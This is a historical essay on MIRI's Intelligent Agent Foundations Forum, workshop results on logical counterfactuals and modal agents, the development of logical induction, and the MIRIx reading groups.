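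MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public on 18 March 2015. Anyone could read it, but only members could post freely. The first members were veterans of the mailing list, who had already used the forum privately for several months. The launch announcement listed eight posts from this period by six people, including three by Fallenstein.

The founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, advised on the design. MathOverflow gives its users more privileges as they earn the trust of others, and the forum adopted a simple version of this:

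1. A newcomer signed in with a Facebook account, which kept out most spam, and could then comment or post a link to something written elsewhere, such as on a personal blog. At first only members and the newcomer could see it.
2. Once one member had clicked "Like", members could reply.
3. Once two members had done so, everyone could see the contribution.
4. If a newcomer linked to good work of their own, the administrators let them post directly.

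This was much more open than the mailing list, which a stranger had no way to discover. It was also quick, since two Likes replaced review by an editor and referees. But two Likes showed only that insiders found a contribution interesting, not that it was correct. Newcomers also had to write something good before they could take a full part in the discussion, and people often need discussion to do that.

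### What was off-topic

The organisers wanted a narrow forum for posts on the problems in MIRI's agenda and the mathematics behind them. They ruled out general advances in AI and machine learning unless a post applied them directly to one of these problems. The same rule covered general mathematical logic, philosophy of mind, futurism, existential risk, effective altruism, human rationality and "non-technical philosophizing".

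An earlier version had gone further and excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. A reader objected that this might rule out the work of making vague questions precise, such as by working through informal cases to see what they have in common, and might also encourage people to put vague ideas into symbols to make them look rigorous. The organisers changed the wording. The reader had a good point, because MIRI itself hoped to turn philosophy problems into math problems, and somebody has to think about them informally first.

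The exclusion of general AI research was more controversial. One reader called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and declined to take part. In the long exchange that followed, critics mainly argued that theory and practice have nearly always advanced together. They gave the example of recommendation systems at Google and Facebook, which might show whisky adverts to alcoholics. In their view, an engineer who made even such a simple system respect its makers' values would help people now and might learn something about the larger problem. They also doubted that theories about agents with unlimited computing power would apply to real AI, which they expected to be a patchwork of special-purpose techniques.

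Someone who worked for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI replied that the rule on topics was less strict than it looked. A small experiment in teaching a system human values would be on-topic, as would a post arguing that deep learning could or could not learn such values, but a report on how well an algorithm did at a standard machine learning task would not. They also argued that designing a safe AI with unlimited computing power seemed easier than designing one with limited power, and that it was hard to say much about the harder problem without progress on the easier one. Their example was Alan Turing, who had worked out the basics of computer science before there were any sufficiently general computers. Other readers answered that Charles Babbage had designed such a computer a century earlier, for practical purposes, and that Konrad Zuse had built one, perhaps without knowing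 of Turing's work.

The history of computing doesn't settle who was right about theory. Either way, MIRI lost something by wording the rule as it did, because engineers were among the people most likely to notice where its assumptions didn't fit real systems. At least one interested reader concluded from the rules that the forum wasn't for them.

### Digests and quick drafts

By 22 March, four days after the launch, three members had written digests of earlier work with links to the details. Jessica Taylor covered reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that use them. Fallenstein covered ways to keep control of an AI, such as "utility indifference", adjusting an agent's goals so that it has no reason to resist being switched off. LaVictoire covered updateless decision theory and the logic of provability. According to MIRI's *April 2015 newsletter* (2015),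 the digests summarised much of the forum's work up to then. They were useful because forum posts appear by date, which is rarely the best order for learning a subject.

The forum also suited MIRI's practice, begun in December 2013, of writing up workshop results immediately. A forum post took less preparation than the technical reports of that month, and its author could correct it the next day. So in its list of meetings, MIRI points to forum posts for the 2015 workshops, whereas it had promised papers and reports for the earlier ones.

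### What would have happened otherwise

To choose between two actions, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each one. This is awkward for a program because its code already determines which action it will take. If it won't take action 1, then "I take action 1" is false, and in logic a false statement implies everything. This is how the agent in the 5-and-10 problem could prove that taking ten dollars would leave it worse off. Researchers want to know which of these implications describe what would really have happened, and they call those logical counterfactuals.

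Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at UCLA who had come to the first of the 2015 workshops, posted a conjecture about counterfactuals from a MIRI workshop. It was soon nicknamed the "trolljecture". Suppose Peano Arithmetic (PA) has a short proof of "if A, then B", and any proof of "if A, then not B" is much longer or doesn't exist. According to the conjecture, B is then what would have happened if A had been true. The reasoning was that a genuine consequence of A usually follows in a few steps, while a spurious one depends on a long proof that A is false.

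One reader was doubtful because some false statements quickly lead to a contradiction. From "5263 = 3126" we can prove anything, for example that some map needs five colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct. But that doesn't seem like something that would be true if the two numbers were equal.

Sam Eisenstat, another guest at the first workshop, found a more damaging problem. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible actions. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that it would pay 0, in roughly the following way:

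1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. It gets 10 only if PA is consistent.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search must have found a proof of "if I take action 1, I get 10".
3. PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1. Together with step 2, this means that PA proves the agent gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This contradicts step 1, so if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

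PA does not prove that action 1 would yield 10. If it did, the agent would take action 1 and PA would again prove its own consistency. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, if it had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

One could reply that our intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable. Eisenstat answered by looking at step 2, which reasons backwards from the agent's action to the search that caused it. This is valid logic, but it isn't how we normally think about what would have happened. If we imagine pushing a barometer needle down by hand, we don't conclude that a storm is coming. Statisticians who study causes handle such cases by cutting the links between an event and its causes and then following only its effects, but nobody had a good equivalent for logical statements.

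At the last workshop of the summer, on 28–30 August, LaVictoire's colleagues and guests returned to the idea. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* credits conversations there with Jonathan Lee of Cambridge and Holger Dell of Saarland University. The revised version scores B between 0 and 1, and the score is close to 1 if the shortest proof of B is much shorter than the shortest proof of "not B". It also allows the assumptions to include true statements we care about, even if the assumptions then contradict each other.

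In Eisenstat's example, we assume that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. It then follows directly from the rules that the agent gets 10. There is also a proof that it gets 0, but that proof is longer and has to use Gödel's theorem. So the score now favours 10, as it should.

The post proposed this as a conjecture for a restricted class of agents and environments, and listed several weaknesses. The scores can't get close to 0 or 1 when a short proof derives a contradiction from the assumptions. We can still use them to say something about how mathematics would look if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because its proof is so long. But they don't explain how mathematicians reasoned fairly sensibly with naive set theory before Russell noticed his paradox, which takes only a few lines to derive.

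The author hoped that even a counterexample would be enlightening. Eisenstat found one, and the post now opens with a note that the new version fails too. The workshops had produced a good question and two failed answers, but a later researcher could still use the idea of measuring counterfactuals by proof length. The post *Counterfactual Induction* combines that idea with logical induction to get definite answers about impossible situations.

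### Programs that wait for each other

The June workshop on decision theory produced a more technical post, *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*. Victoria Krakovna of Harvard began work on it there with LaVictoire, Fallenstein and János Kramár, who had been a guest in May. The April 2013 method for working out the result of a match between modal agents works only if the programs involve finitely many claims about what is provable. Krakovna wanted to know what happens when infinitely many programs refer to one another.

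Her example was ProcrastinationBot, a sequence of programs in which number N cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with number N+1. Each program's decision thus depends on the next program, and there is no last one. Krakovna showed that they all cooperate with each other. If we ignore some differences between their proof systems, the argument from Löb's theorem is the same as for FairBot, except that S now stands for "every ProcrastinationBot cooperates with every other".

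The name ProcrastinationBot recalls the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for a later agent to press. The outcome differs because a ProcrastinationBot cooperates when it finds the proof it is searching for, while the agents in the paradox do nothing when they find theirs.

On 29 July, about six weeks after the workshop, Kramár (2015) reported in *Infinite Modal Combat* what he and Kuba Stechly had worked out at the summer fellows programme. If all members of an infinite family of programs follow the same rule, each behaves just like a single program that refers to itself wherever the members refer to one another. Kramár counted the ProcrastinationBots, Krakovna's example, among these families. The corresponding single program is essentially FairBot, so the example was less new than it looked.

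If the members may follow different rules, the matches can become impossible to calculate. Kramár described a family whose first member cooperates with itself only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Nobody has proved or disproved this, so nobody knows whether that member cooperates with itself.

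He also considered what he called "the holy grail of modal combat", a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it. No such program can exist in this setting. If it did, we could build a second program that defects exactly when the first would cooperate, and two copies of the second program would never settle on an action, which is the liar paradox again.

Kramár sketched one infinite program that was easy to calculate and seemed to behave unlike any finite one. He left open whether a general theory could include such programs while excluding the Collatz one. His post has no comments. The sequence is still a small success for the introductory format, because two guests of three-day workshops continued the work afterward and one of them recruited a third person.

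### Is coherence worth having?

The August workshop on logical uncertainty led to a post entitled "What's logical coherence for anyway?". The question is reasonable, because a coherent reasoner whose axioms include arithmetic is never uncertain about the result of a calculation. A program may approach coherence if it runs forever, but we can infer little from this about the probabilities it assigns after a minute.

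The traditional reason to want coherence is the Dutch book argument, that someone whose probabilities break the rules can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments*, another forum post, discusses which kinds of Dutch book argument apply to a reasoner that is still thinking. It also separates two problems that its author and Garrabrant had not clearly distinguished before: choosing initial probabilities for logical statements, and using a quick calculation to predict the result of a slow one. How to connect them was still an open problem.

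On 14 August, five days after the workshop, Garrabrant proposed a standard called uniform coherence in his series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* and warned that it might be a bad definition. A later post in the series contains a proof, credited mostly to Fallenstein, that a modified version of Demski's prior meets the standard. Garrabrant then found a better definition and linked to it at the top of his original post, a revision that would have been far harder to make to a journal article.

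### Posts as a measure of progress

When someone asked Soares in June 2015 how MIRI measured its success, he joked that the first measure was the number of Friendly AIs it had produced. He then named the number of forum posts, along with papers, conferences, workshop guests and the number of people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. He included progress on the core problems, but called this "a very fuzzy metric", which was why he also tracked the more concrete numbers.

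The number of posts is not very informative. Garrabrant's conjecture led to at least three posts and was refuted. Those posts were worth writing because other people could see what had failed and why, but they were not three times as much progress as a single post with a correct theorem. For an institute that wanted to start a field, a much better measure seems to be the number of outsiders with technical results, which would include Eisenstat, Krakovna and Kramár.

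The forum's great advantage was speed. Eisenstat could refute a conjecture while its author was still thinking about it, whereas Sawin and Demski's report on the July 2013 workshop had taken 17 months to come out. He also showed that the forum's readers could find serious errors without a formal review. They may have been as good as most referees at judging whether a proof was correct.

Forum participants were less suited to judging whether a problem was worth working on, since many had come through MIRI's mailing list or workshops and already thought it was. A referee from another field might have asked why anyone should care about infinite families of programs, or pointed to existing work on the same question. Referees also make authors explain their work to people unfamiliar with it. Many posts assumed that readers knew what "modal UDT" or a Kripke frame was, and Muehlhauser had already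 heard from leading researchers that MIRI's writing took too much effort to follow. The digests helped, but they were written for people who had already decided to read the forum.

Soares seems to have recognised the problem. He expected MIRI to engage more with mainstream academia under his leadership, and he counted papers in prestigious journals and conferences separately from others. The forum worked well for drafts, as long as someone later turned the best of them into papers.

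### The archive

In 2018 the research forum became part of the AI Alignment Forum, which the team behind LessWrong runs for alignment research of all kinds. Many of the old posts are still there, often with their comments, and LessWrong also has copies.

The dates are less reliable. For example, Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, posted under his username cousin_it, is now dated 24 August 2017, but MIRI listed it among the existing posts when it launched the forum in March 2015. Anyone establishing who had an idea first should therefore check the date against other records.

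## The Los Angeles group and logical induction

Logical induction is the research that people most often credit to a MIRIx group. MIRI published the method, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, in September 2016. It grew out of the work of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who started the first MIRIx group in Los Angeles in April 2014. Garrabrant later described its development month by month in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He wrote from memory and wasn't always sure what he had known when, but his account is detailed enough to show who had each idea and where.

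### Two people with the same problem

In 2013 Garrabrant wondered how an agent should merge its probabilities for two statements when it discovers that they are equivalent. This led him to a method for assigning probabilities to all the statements of a theory. The method repeatedly finds a set of statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 and adjusts the probabilities if they don't. He conjectured that the probabilities would eventually converge, but he had no proof.

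In December 2013 Garrabrant described the method to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at the local LessWrong meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own proposal, the prior that builds a theory from random sentences. Garrabrant came to agree, and to think Demski's version was better. He felt he had been very lucky, because Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem.

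The following April, they and a few others began to hold meetings modelled on MIRI's workshops. They called them something like "mini MIRI workshops" until MIRI asked them to stop, because the name suggested that MIRI was running them. MIRI proposed "MIRIx" instead, after TEDx, the name under which independent organisers hold local versions of TED conferences. Garrabrant had never contacted MIRI before, even to apply for a workshop.

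The group met at an institute of the University of Southern California, and MIRI paid for the food. The announcement of its June meeting, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, invited anyone who could follow MIRI's publications. Attendees needed some mathematics but no experience of AI. The main questions were how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements and to statements about its own probabilities. The organisers ruled out work on making such an agent fast enough for practical use, to respect MIRI's guidelines on research that might increase the danger from AI.

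The group first tried to prove Garrabrant's conjecture, but gave up on his method after finding a serious fault in it. With this method, learning that A implies B could make B much less likely, which should never happen. Whenever B is true, "A implies B" is also true, so learning the implication rules out only cases in which B is false. For example, if A and B are two independent coin tosses, the implication rules out the case where A is true and B is false, and the probability of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

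### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano and presented the method they had given up on. The group also discussed the digits of π and the idea that a reasoner should give probability 1/10 to a very late digit being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project, which he called the Benford test, for the Los Angeles group.

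The name comes from Benford's law, which is about first digits. A number begins with 1 if it lies between 1 and 2, between 10 and 20, between 100 and 200, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase has the same length, these intervals take up log₁₀ 2 of the line, or about 30.1 per cent. So if a sequence of numbers is spread evenly along this scale, about 30.1 per cent of them begin with 1. For example, three of the first ten powers of 2 begin with 1 (1, 16 and 128), as do 301 of the first thousand.

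Garrabrant applied this to the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by n = 4 even the number of digits in Ackermann(n) is too long to write down. Nobody can calculate these numbers in practice, but there is no known reason for their first digits to be unusual. A good reasoner should therefore give a probability of about 0.301 to "Ackermann(n) begins with 1".

In the general test, an algorithm works through a fixed list of statements. It has a limited time to compute a probability for the nth statement, and this limit may grow with n. Suppose that some of the statements form a series in which a proportion p are true, and that no sufficiently fast program can find any further pattern in the series. The algorithm passes if its probabilities for these statements approach p.

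This is hard because the algorithm has to find for itself which grouping of statements gives the best predictions. For example, half of the statements on the list may be true, but only 30 per cent of those about first digits.

Participants in MIRI's December 2013 workshop had already run into a similar problem with Demski's prior, described in *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, but could not say precisely what a better method should do. The Benford test made that requirement precise enough that an algorithm could definitely pass or fail it.

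The group worked on the test for about six months, and everything it tried failed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, though he considered it "really hacky and ugly" and expected writing it up to be a chore. He asked Muehlhauser for a summer job at MIRI so he could turn it into a paper, and became a MIRI contractor instead.

### Two algorithms and one idea

Garrabrant attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015 and got into the habit of writing forum posts there. He then noticed that his algorithm's probability for a single statement might never converge. Demski's prior did converge to a coherent set of probabilities, but it handled patterns badly. Garrabrant decided to look for one algorithm that would both converge coherently and handle patterns well, hoping that the harder task would force him to find something less artificial.

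In July, at MIRI's first summer fellows programme, Garrabrant defined an intermediate goal called inductive coherence, which requires a reasoner's probabilities to behave sensibly in some ways before they reach their limit. For example, given a long series of triples of statements with exactly one true statement in each, the reasoner's three probabilities for the nth triple on day n should add up to nearly 1, even if it can't yet tell which statement is true. He had no algorithm that achieved inductive coherence, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior did.

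By November Garrabrant had a much cleaner way to pass the Benford test, which he presented at a seminar in Berkeley. It used "sleeping experts", a technique for combining many forecasters that lets each one abstain on some days. A forecaster that is good only at first digits can make predictions when a first digit comes up and abstain the rest of the time.

He started full-time work at MIRI in December. He found a stronger version of the Benford test, which his algorithm failed. In January 2016 he solved that version too, using a lemma that his colleague Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose, and the two began writing a paper.

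His main insight, which came while he was walking to work in February, was that his two goals were special cases of a single requirement. A gambler starts with a finite amount of money, sees the reasoner's probabilities every day and can bet against them at any time. The requirement is that no such gambler can win an unlimited amount. Probabilities that meet it pass the Benford test and are coherent in the limit, because one type of gambler would profit from a reasoner that failed the test, and another type from one that was incoherent.

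Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. They still had to show that such probabilities exist, which is difficult because the bets depend on the probabilities, which must themselves be set in anticipation of the bets. Taylor first pointed out that they could use continuity, as in her work on reflective oracles, by allowing only gamblers whose bets change gradually as the probabilities change. She and Garrabrant had a proof the same day. They also checked that such gamblers were enough to enforce both goals.

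The team spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, but the algorithm barely needed improvement. For much of that time, they weren't sure whether to make it public.

One reader of Garrabrant's history thought that the jump to betting seemed to come from nowhere, and guessed that Dutch book theorems had been very important to it. This seems right, since *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls Dutch book arguments "a key inspiration". It also credits the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells, who had called for a weaker form of the argument. Under the usual form, anyone who doesn't know all of logic is irrational, because a bookie who knows a single theorem that they don't can take their money. Garrabrant contributed a precise weaker form that still implied everything he wanted.

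### Prices and traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement probability 0.7 has to buy and sell that statement's shares at 70 cents, and it can set new prices each day.

A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proven statements. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to predict what will appear on the list.

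A trader is a program that uses the prices so far to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The amounts it trades must also change continuously with the prices.

To judge whether a trader is winning, we value its holdings under every way of labelling undecided statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit.

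Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but cannot determine which. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10.

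### Why unbeatable prices exist

Traders have to be continuous because of statements like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents", a variant of the liar sentence. The statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so a trader should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. But a continuous trader that goes from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

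In effect, traders see prices only to a limited precision. Participants in the November 2012 workshop had similarly settled for a reasoner that knows its own probabilities almost exactly.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a logical inductor:

1. List all the permitted traders, and take more of them into account each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any trades that could lose more than that. Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader has to risk, so include copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
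3. Combine all the copies into one big trader, the "trading firm". Give the later traders and the larger budgets so little weight that the firm's total possible loss is finite.
4. Each day, find prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit, however the undecided statements turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and a program can search for a good enough approximation.

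If any trader could exploit these prices, a copy of it with a large enough budget could too, and so could the firm. But the firm's tiny daily profits add up to a finite amount, so no trader can exploit the prices.

### How the criterion achieves both goals

Suppose a reasoner's price for "Ackermann(n) begins with 1" stays near 50 cents. A trader can sell one share for each new n. It will eventually have to pay out $1 on about 30 per cent of these shares, so it gains about 20 cents a share on average. If it limits the number of unsettled bets it holds, its losses are bounded but its gains are unlimited. If the price stays too low, a trader can profit in the same way by buying. So the price must approach 30.1 cents, as the Benford test requires.

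This assumes that the first digits have this frequency and that no permitted trader can predict them better. If one could, it would profit until the prices reflected its predictions.

To be coherent in the limit, prices first have to converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60 each time. The trader in the proof must never hold more than one share. Otherwise it might buy ten shares on the first swing, a hundred on the second and a thousand on the third, and its possible losses would have no limit.

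The final prices must also obey the laws of probability. Suppose φ and ψ can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while the price of "φ or ψ" settles at 80 cents. A trader can then buy φ and ψ separately for a total of 70 cents and sell "φ or ψ" for 80. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat this every day.

The paper lists 17 properties that a good reasoner about logic should perhaps have, many of them from earlier literature. The method has the first 12. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other 10 follow. This is the best argument for the criterion, because it suggests that resisting exploitation captures something general about good reasoning, much as the original Dutch book argument did for ordinary probability.

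A logical inductor can therefore assign high probability to statements before they are proved. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. We can still prove it for each input by running the program, which might take one day for the first input, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. If the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" kept dropping well below $1, a trader could buy a share each time and profit when the proof arrived. So the price of the nth statement on day n must approach $1 as n grows, long before the program finishes running on that input.

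The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose claims kept turning out to be right even when he gave no proof. But the reasoner's advantage over the theorem prover is measured in days, without regard to how much computing each day's prices require. The advantage is therefore real only for calculations that take even longer than computing those prices.

A logical inductor also learns its own current probabilities to any fixed degree of accuracy. This comes close to the computable version of the November 2012 result that Yudkowsky had called for, although the inductor reaches that accuracy only eventually.

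The method never reaches certainty about a universal statement that is true but unprovable from the axioms. Such certainty is the thirteenth property on the paper's list, and the paper cites Sawin and Demski's theorem from the July 2013 workshop to explain why it cannot be achieved.

The doubt remains because another trader could otherwise exploit the prices. Suppose the axioms don't refute a statement, but its price falls towards zero. A trader with $1 can spend up to 50 cents on a share once the price is below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another once it is below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but it can collect any number of shares that might each be worth $1. This counts as exploitation even if the shares never pay out, so the price can't approach zero. By a similar argument, the price of a statement that the axioms don't prove can't approach $1.

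### What it doesn't provide

Logical induction has no direct use in building software. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the algorithm uses its resources very inefficiently. They didn't state a running time, since this depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders.

A deeper limitation is that the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set every price on day 23 to zero, or even if we make its prices bad for the first trillion days. Good behaviour has to begin eventually, but the criterion puts no limit on how long that takes.

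No cleverer analysis could provide a general deadline. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the statement's price must be within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable:

1. Search for a proof. At the same time, calculate the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins, and check whether the price misses any of them.
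2. If the statement is provable, the search will find a proof.
3. If it isn't provable, its price approaches something below $1, so it will eventually miss a deadline.

One of the two searches would always end, so the program could decide whether any given statement is provable. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for theories as strong as arithmetic.

An agent also can't direct a logical inductor to concentrate on a particular question, such as whether a bridge design is safe. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the logical induction paper without proofs, acknowledges that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". This is awkward for MIRI, which wanted theory that would make an AI's reasoning easier to understand.

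### How mathematicians responded

MIRI announced the paper on 12 September 2016, and it attracted more interest from established researchers than most of the institute's earlier work. Scott Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist, recommended it to mathematicians, computer scientists and economists in *Stuff That's Happened* (2016). He called it a "sophisticated paper" and said he couldn't do it justice in a paragraph. The result also helped change how Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's funders, viewed the institute's research.

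In the comments under Aaronson's post, Matt Leifer argued that the paper solved a pseudo-problem. In his view, the Dutch book argument forbids only bets that an agent believes are certain to lose, so a mathematician who doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable can bet on it without being irrational. He gave the example of someone who thinks that the next car can't be both red and green. That person can reasonably add the two probabilities together until they see a red car with green stripes.

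Another reader replied that MIRI wanted provable safety, so it needed probabilities for statements in a formal language. A further problem with Leifer's view is that it allows a mathematician to be uncertain but provides no guidance on how uncertain to be before noticing how two statements are related. Logical induction provides some, at least in the long run.

A longer discussion took place on the n-Category Café, a blog for mathematicians, where Qiaochu Yuan introduced the paper in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). He hoped that it might clarify informal probabilistic arguments, such as those suggesting that there are no more Fermat primes to find. Yuan had attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop, but several of the people who answered him had no obvious connection to the institute. One reader, Oscar Cunningham, explained the trading firm, the central idea of the 130-page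 paper, in three short paragraphs.

The philosopher David Corfield was interested in why mathematicians gain confidence in a conjecture. Suppose you have a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and still passed this check, your confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. An ideal reasoner who knew all the consequences of the formula from the start could not gain confidence this way.

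Corfield was disappointed that the algorithm couldn't look for evidence about a chosen conjecture. He thought mathematicians' hunches depended mostly on analogies, such as Leonhard Euler's decision to treat the sine function like an ordinary polynomial. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If a fast program can list pairs of statements from two areas of mathematics, and the statements in each pair are usually both true or both false, the prices will come to reflect this.

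The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies would fit such a list. Yuan added that how people use analogies is more a question for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think. This distinction is fair, but a theory of ideal reasoning that doesn't explain how to choose questions leaves out much of what makes someone a good mathematician.

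Terence Tao mentioned related work by Boaz Barak, who was trying to model logical uncertainty within complexity theory but didn't yet have a rigorous framework. John Baez, who had been to MIRI's December 2013 workshop, recommended economists' work on decision-makers for whom thinking takes time and resources. Soares hoped that logical induction would lead to a good theory of such decision-makers.

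MIRI's own researchers made larger claims. Critch's (2016) seminar slides, which share the title *Logical Induction* with the paper, include a table that puts the "Garrabrant inductor" beside the utility maximiser of economics and the Bayesian reasoner of probability theory. The table lists simple axioms for the two older theories, but only three question marks for logical uncertainty.

Logical induction seems to have attracted later academic interest. A notice for a University of Cambridge talk, *Logical Induction*, lists the construction and its implications for aligning an AI's values among the topics. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls Garrabrant's method the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" and uses it as a starting point for markets in claims that nobody can settle. An ordinary prediction market that paid out when someone found a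 proof would only measure whether a statement is provable. Logical induction can also give sensible prices to statements that are neither provable nor refutable, which the 2024 paper needed for its markets.

### How much the group contributed

Chance played a large part, since Garrabrant happened to live near Demski. But their meeting was not pure coincidence, because LessWrong meetups attracted people who had read Yudkowsky's writing, and MIRI's July 2013 workshop had brought Demski back to logical uncertainty.

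The group's clearest achievement is the first algorithm that passed the Benford test. Garrabrant found it after the group had spent six months on the problem, before he had attended a MIRI workshop or worked for MIRI. This cost MIRI little more than some meals. The group also brought him into contact with the institute. MIRI had been inviting applications from mathematicians since 2013, but Garrabrant hadn't applied, though he was already working on one of its central problems. Four months after the group began, he was discussing that problem with MIRI's researchers in person.

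Participants in MIRI's December 2013 workshop had already struggled with a version of the problem, and Garrabrant proposed the Benford test shortly after visiting MIRI, where the digits of π had come up. The group turned the problem into a precise test and kept working on it.

The step from that test to logical induction took another eleven months, during which Garrabrant was first a contractor and then an employee. He seems to have come away from the May workshop with a habit of writing rather than a theorem. Inductive coherence, which he defined at the fellows programme, was a useful intermediate goal, but the logical induction criterion is much stronger.

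Paid time was probably more important. He had the main insight about two months after starting full-time work, and Taylor, who wasn't one of the group's founders, was there to supply the missing idea the same day. He might have solved the problem without a salary, but it would probably have taken longer, and he would have had to find someone else who knew about reflective oracles. Even then, five people shared the work of turning the idea into a paper.

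Logical induction is good evidence that a local group can help someone find a collaborator and a research problem, but much weaker evidence that one can produce a major theorem by itself. MIRI also gained two researchers. Its list of workshops identifies both Garrabrant and Demski as staff by November 2017. Both had been working on logical uncertainty before they started the group, an advantage MIRI couldn't give other groups by paying their expenses.

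## The other MIRIx groups: reading, recruiting and occasional results

MIRI opened the MIRIx programme to applicants on 29 May 2014, about a month after the Los Angeles group began to meet (MIRI, 2014). It wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to organise their own meetings, from a reading session with friends to several days of research. MIRI repaid their expenses and sent them advice on running a workshop. Sometimes one of its researchers attended a group's first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions.

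MIRI said it paid for the groups to get more people thinking about AI safety problems and to find researchers it could invite to its own workshops or hire. It did not mention new theorems, although progress on the open problems had been one of its aims for the 2013 workshops. By this standard, a group that never proved anything had still succeeded if it read a few papers and brought one able student to MIRI's attention.

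### One meeting in Waterloo

Sam Eisenstat, who later refuted Garrabrant's conjecture about counterfactuals, organised a group in Waterloo, Canada. Eisenstat described its 7 February meeting that same night in *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015), sent to the local LessWrong mailing list. Four people came, with three texts to discuss: a post by Fallenstein, a paper by Christiano, and Demski's 2012 paper on building a theory from random sentences. They spent most of their time on Christiano's paper, which is about assigning probabilities without knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. They read through it and stopped at anything that seemed interesting or confusing.

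One such place was the rule for revising probabilities after learning something new, which uses a quantity called Bregman divergence. The group worked out why using it makes sense. Roughly, a Bregman divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so a reasoner can use it to accept new information while changing its probabilities as little as possible.

There are many Bregman divergences, and they give different answers. Suppose three possibilities have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we learn that the third is false. If we measure distance by summing the squares of the changes, the smallest change adds 0.1 to each of the other two, giving 0.6 and 0.4. Another Bregman divergence, based on entropy, keeps the two in proportion and gives 0.625 and 0.375, the same result as ordinary probability theory.

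One participant in the group also noticed that Christiano's definition of trivially equivalent statements leads to something related to quantum logic, in which "A and (B or C)" can differ from "(A and B) or (A and C)". Eisenstat explained why priors similar to the one in Fallenstein's post are dogmatic, meaning that they give probability 0 to something that could still be true, so no evidence can make the reasoner believe it. Eisenstat conjectured that Fallenstein's own prior is dogmatic too.

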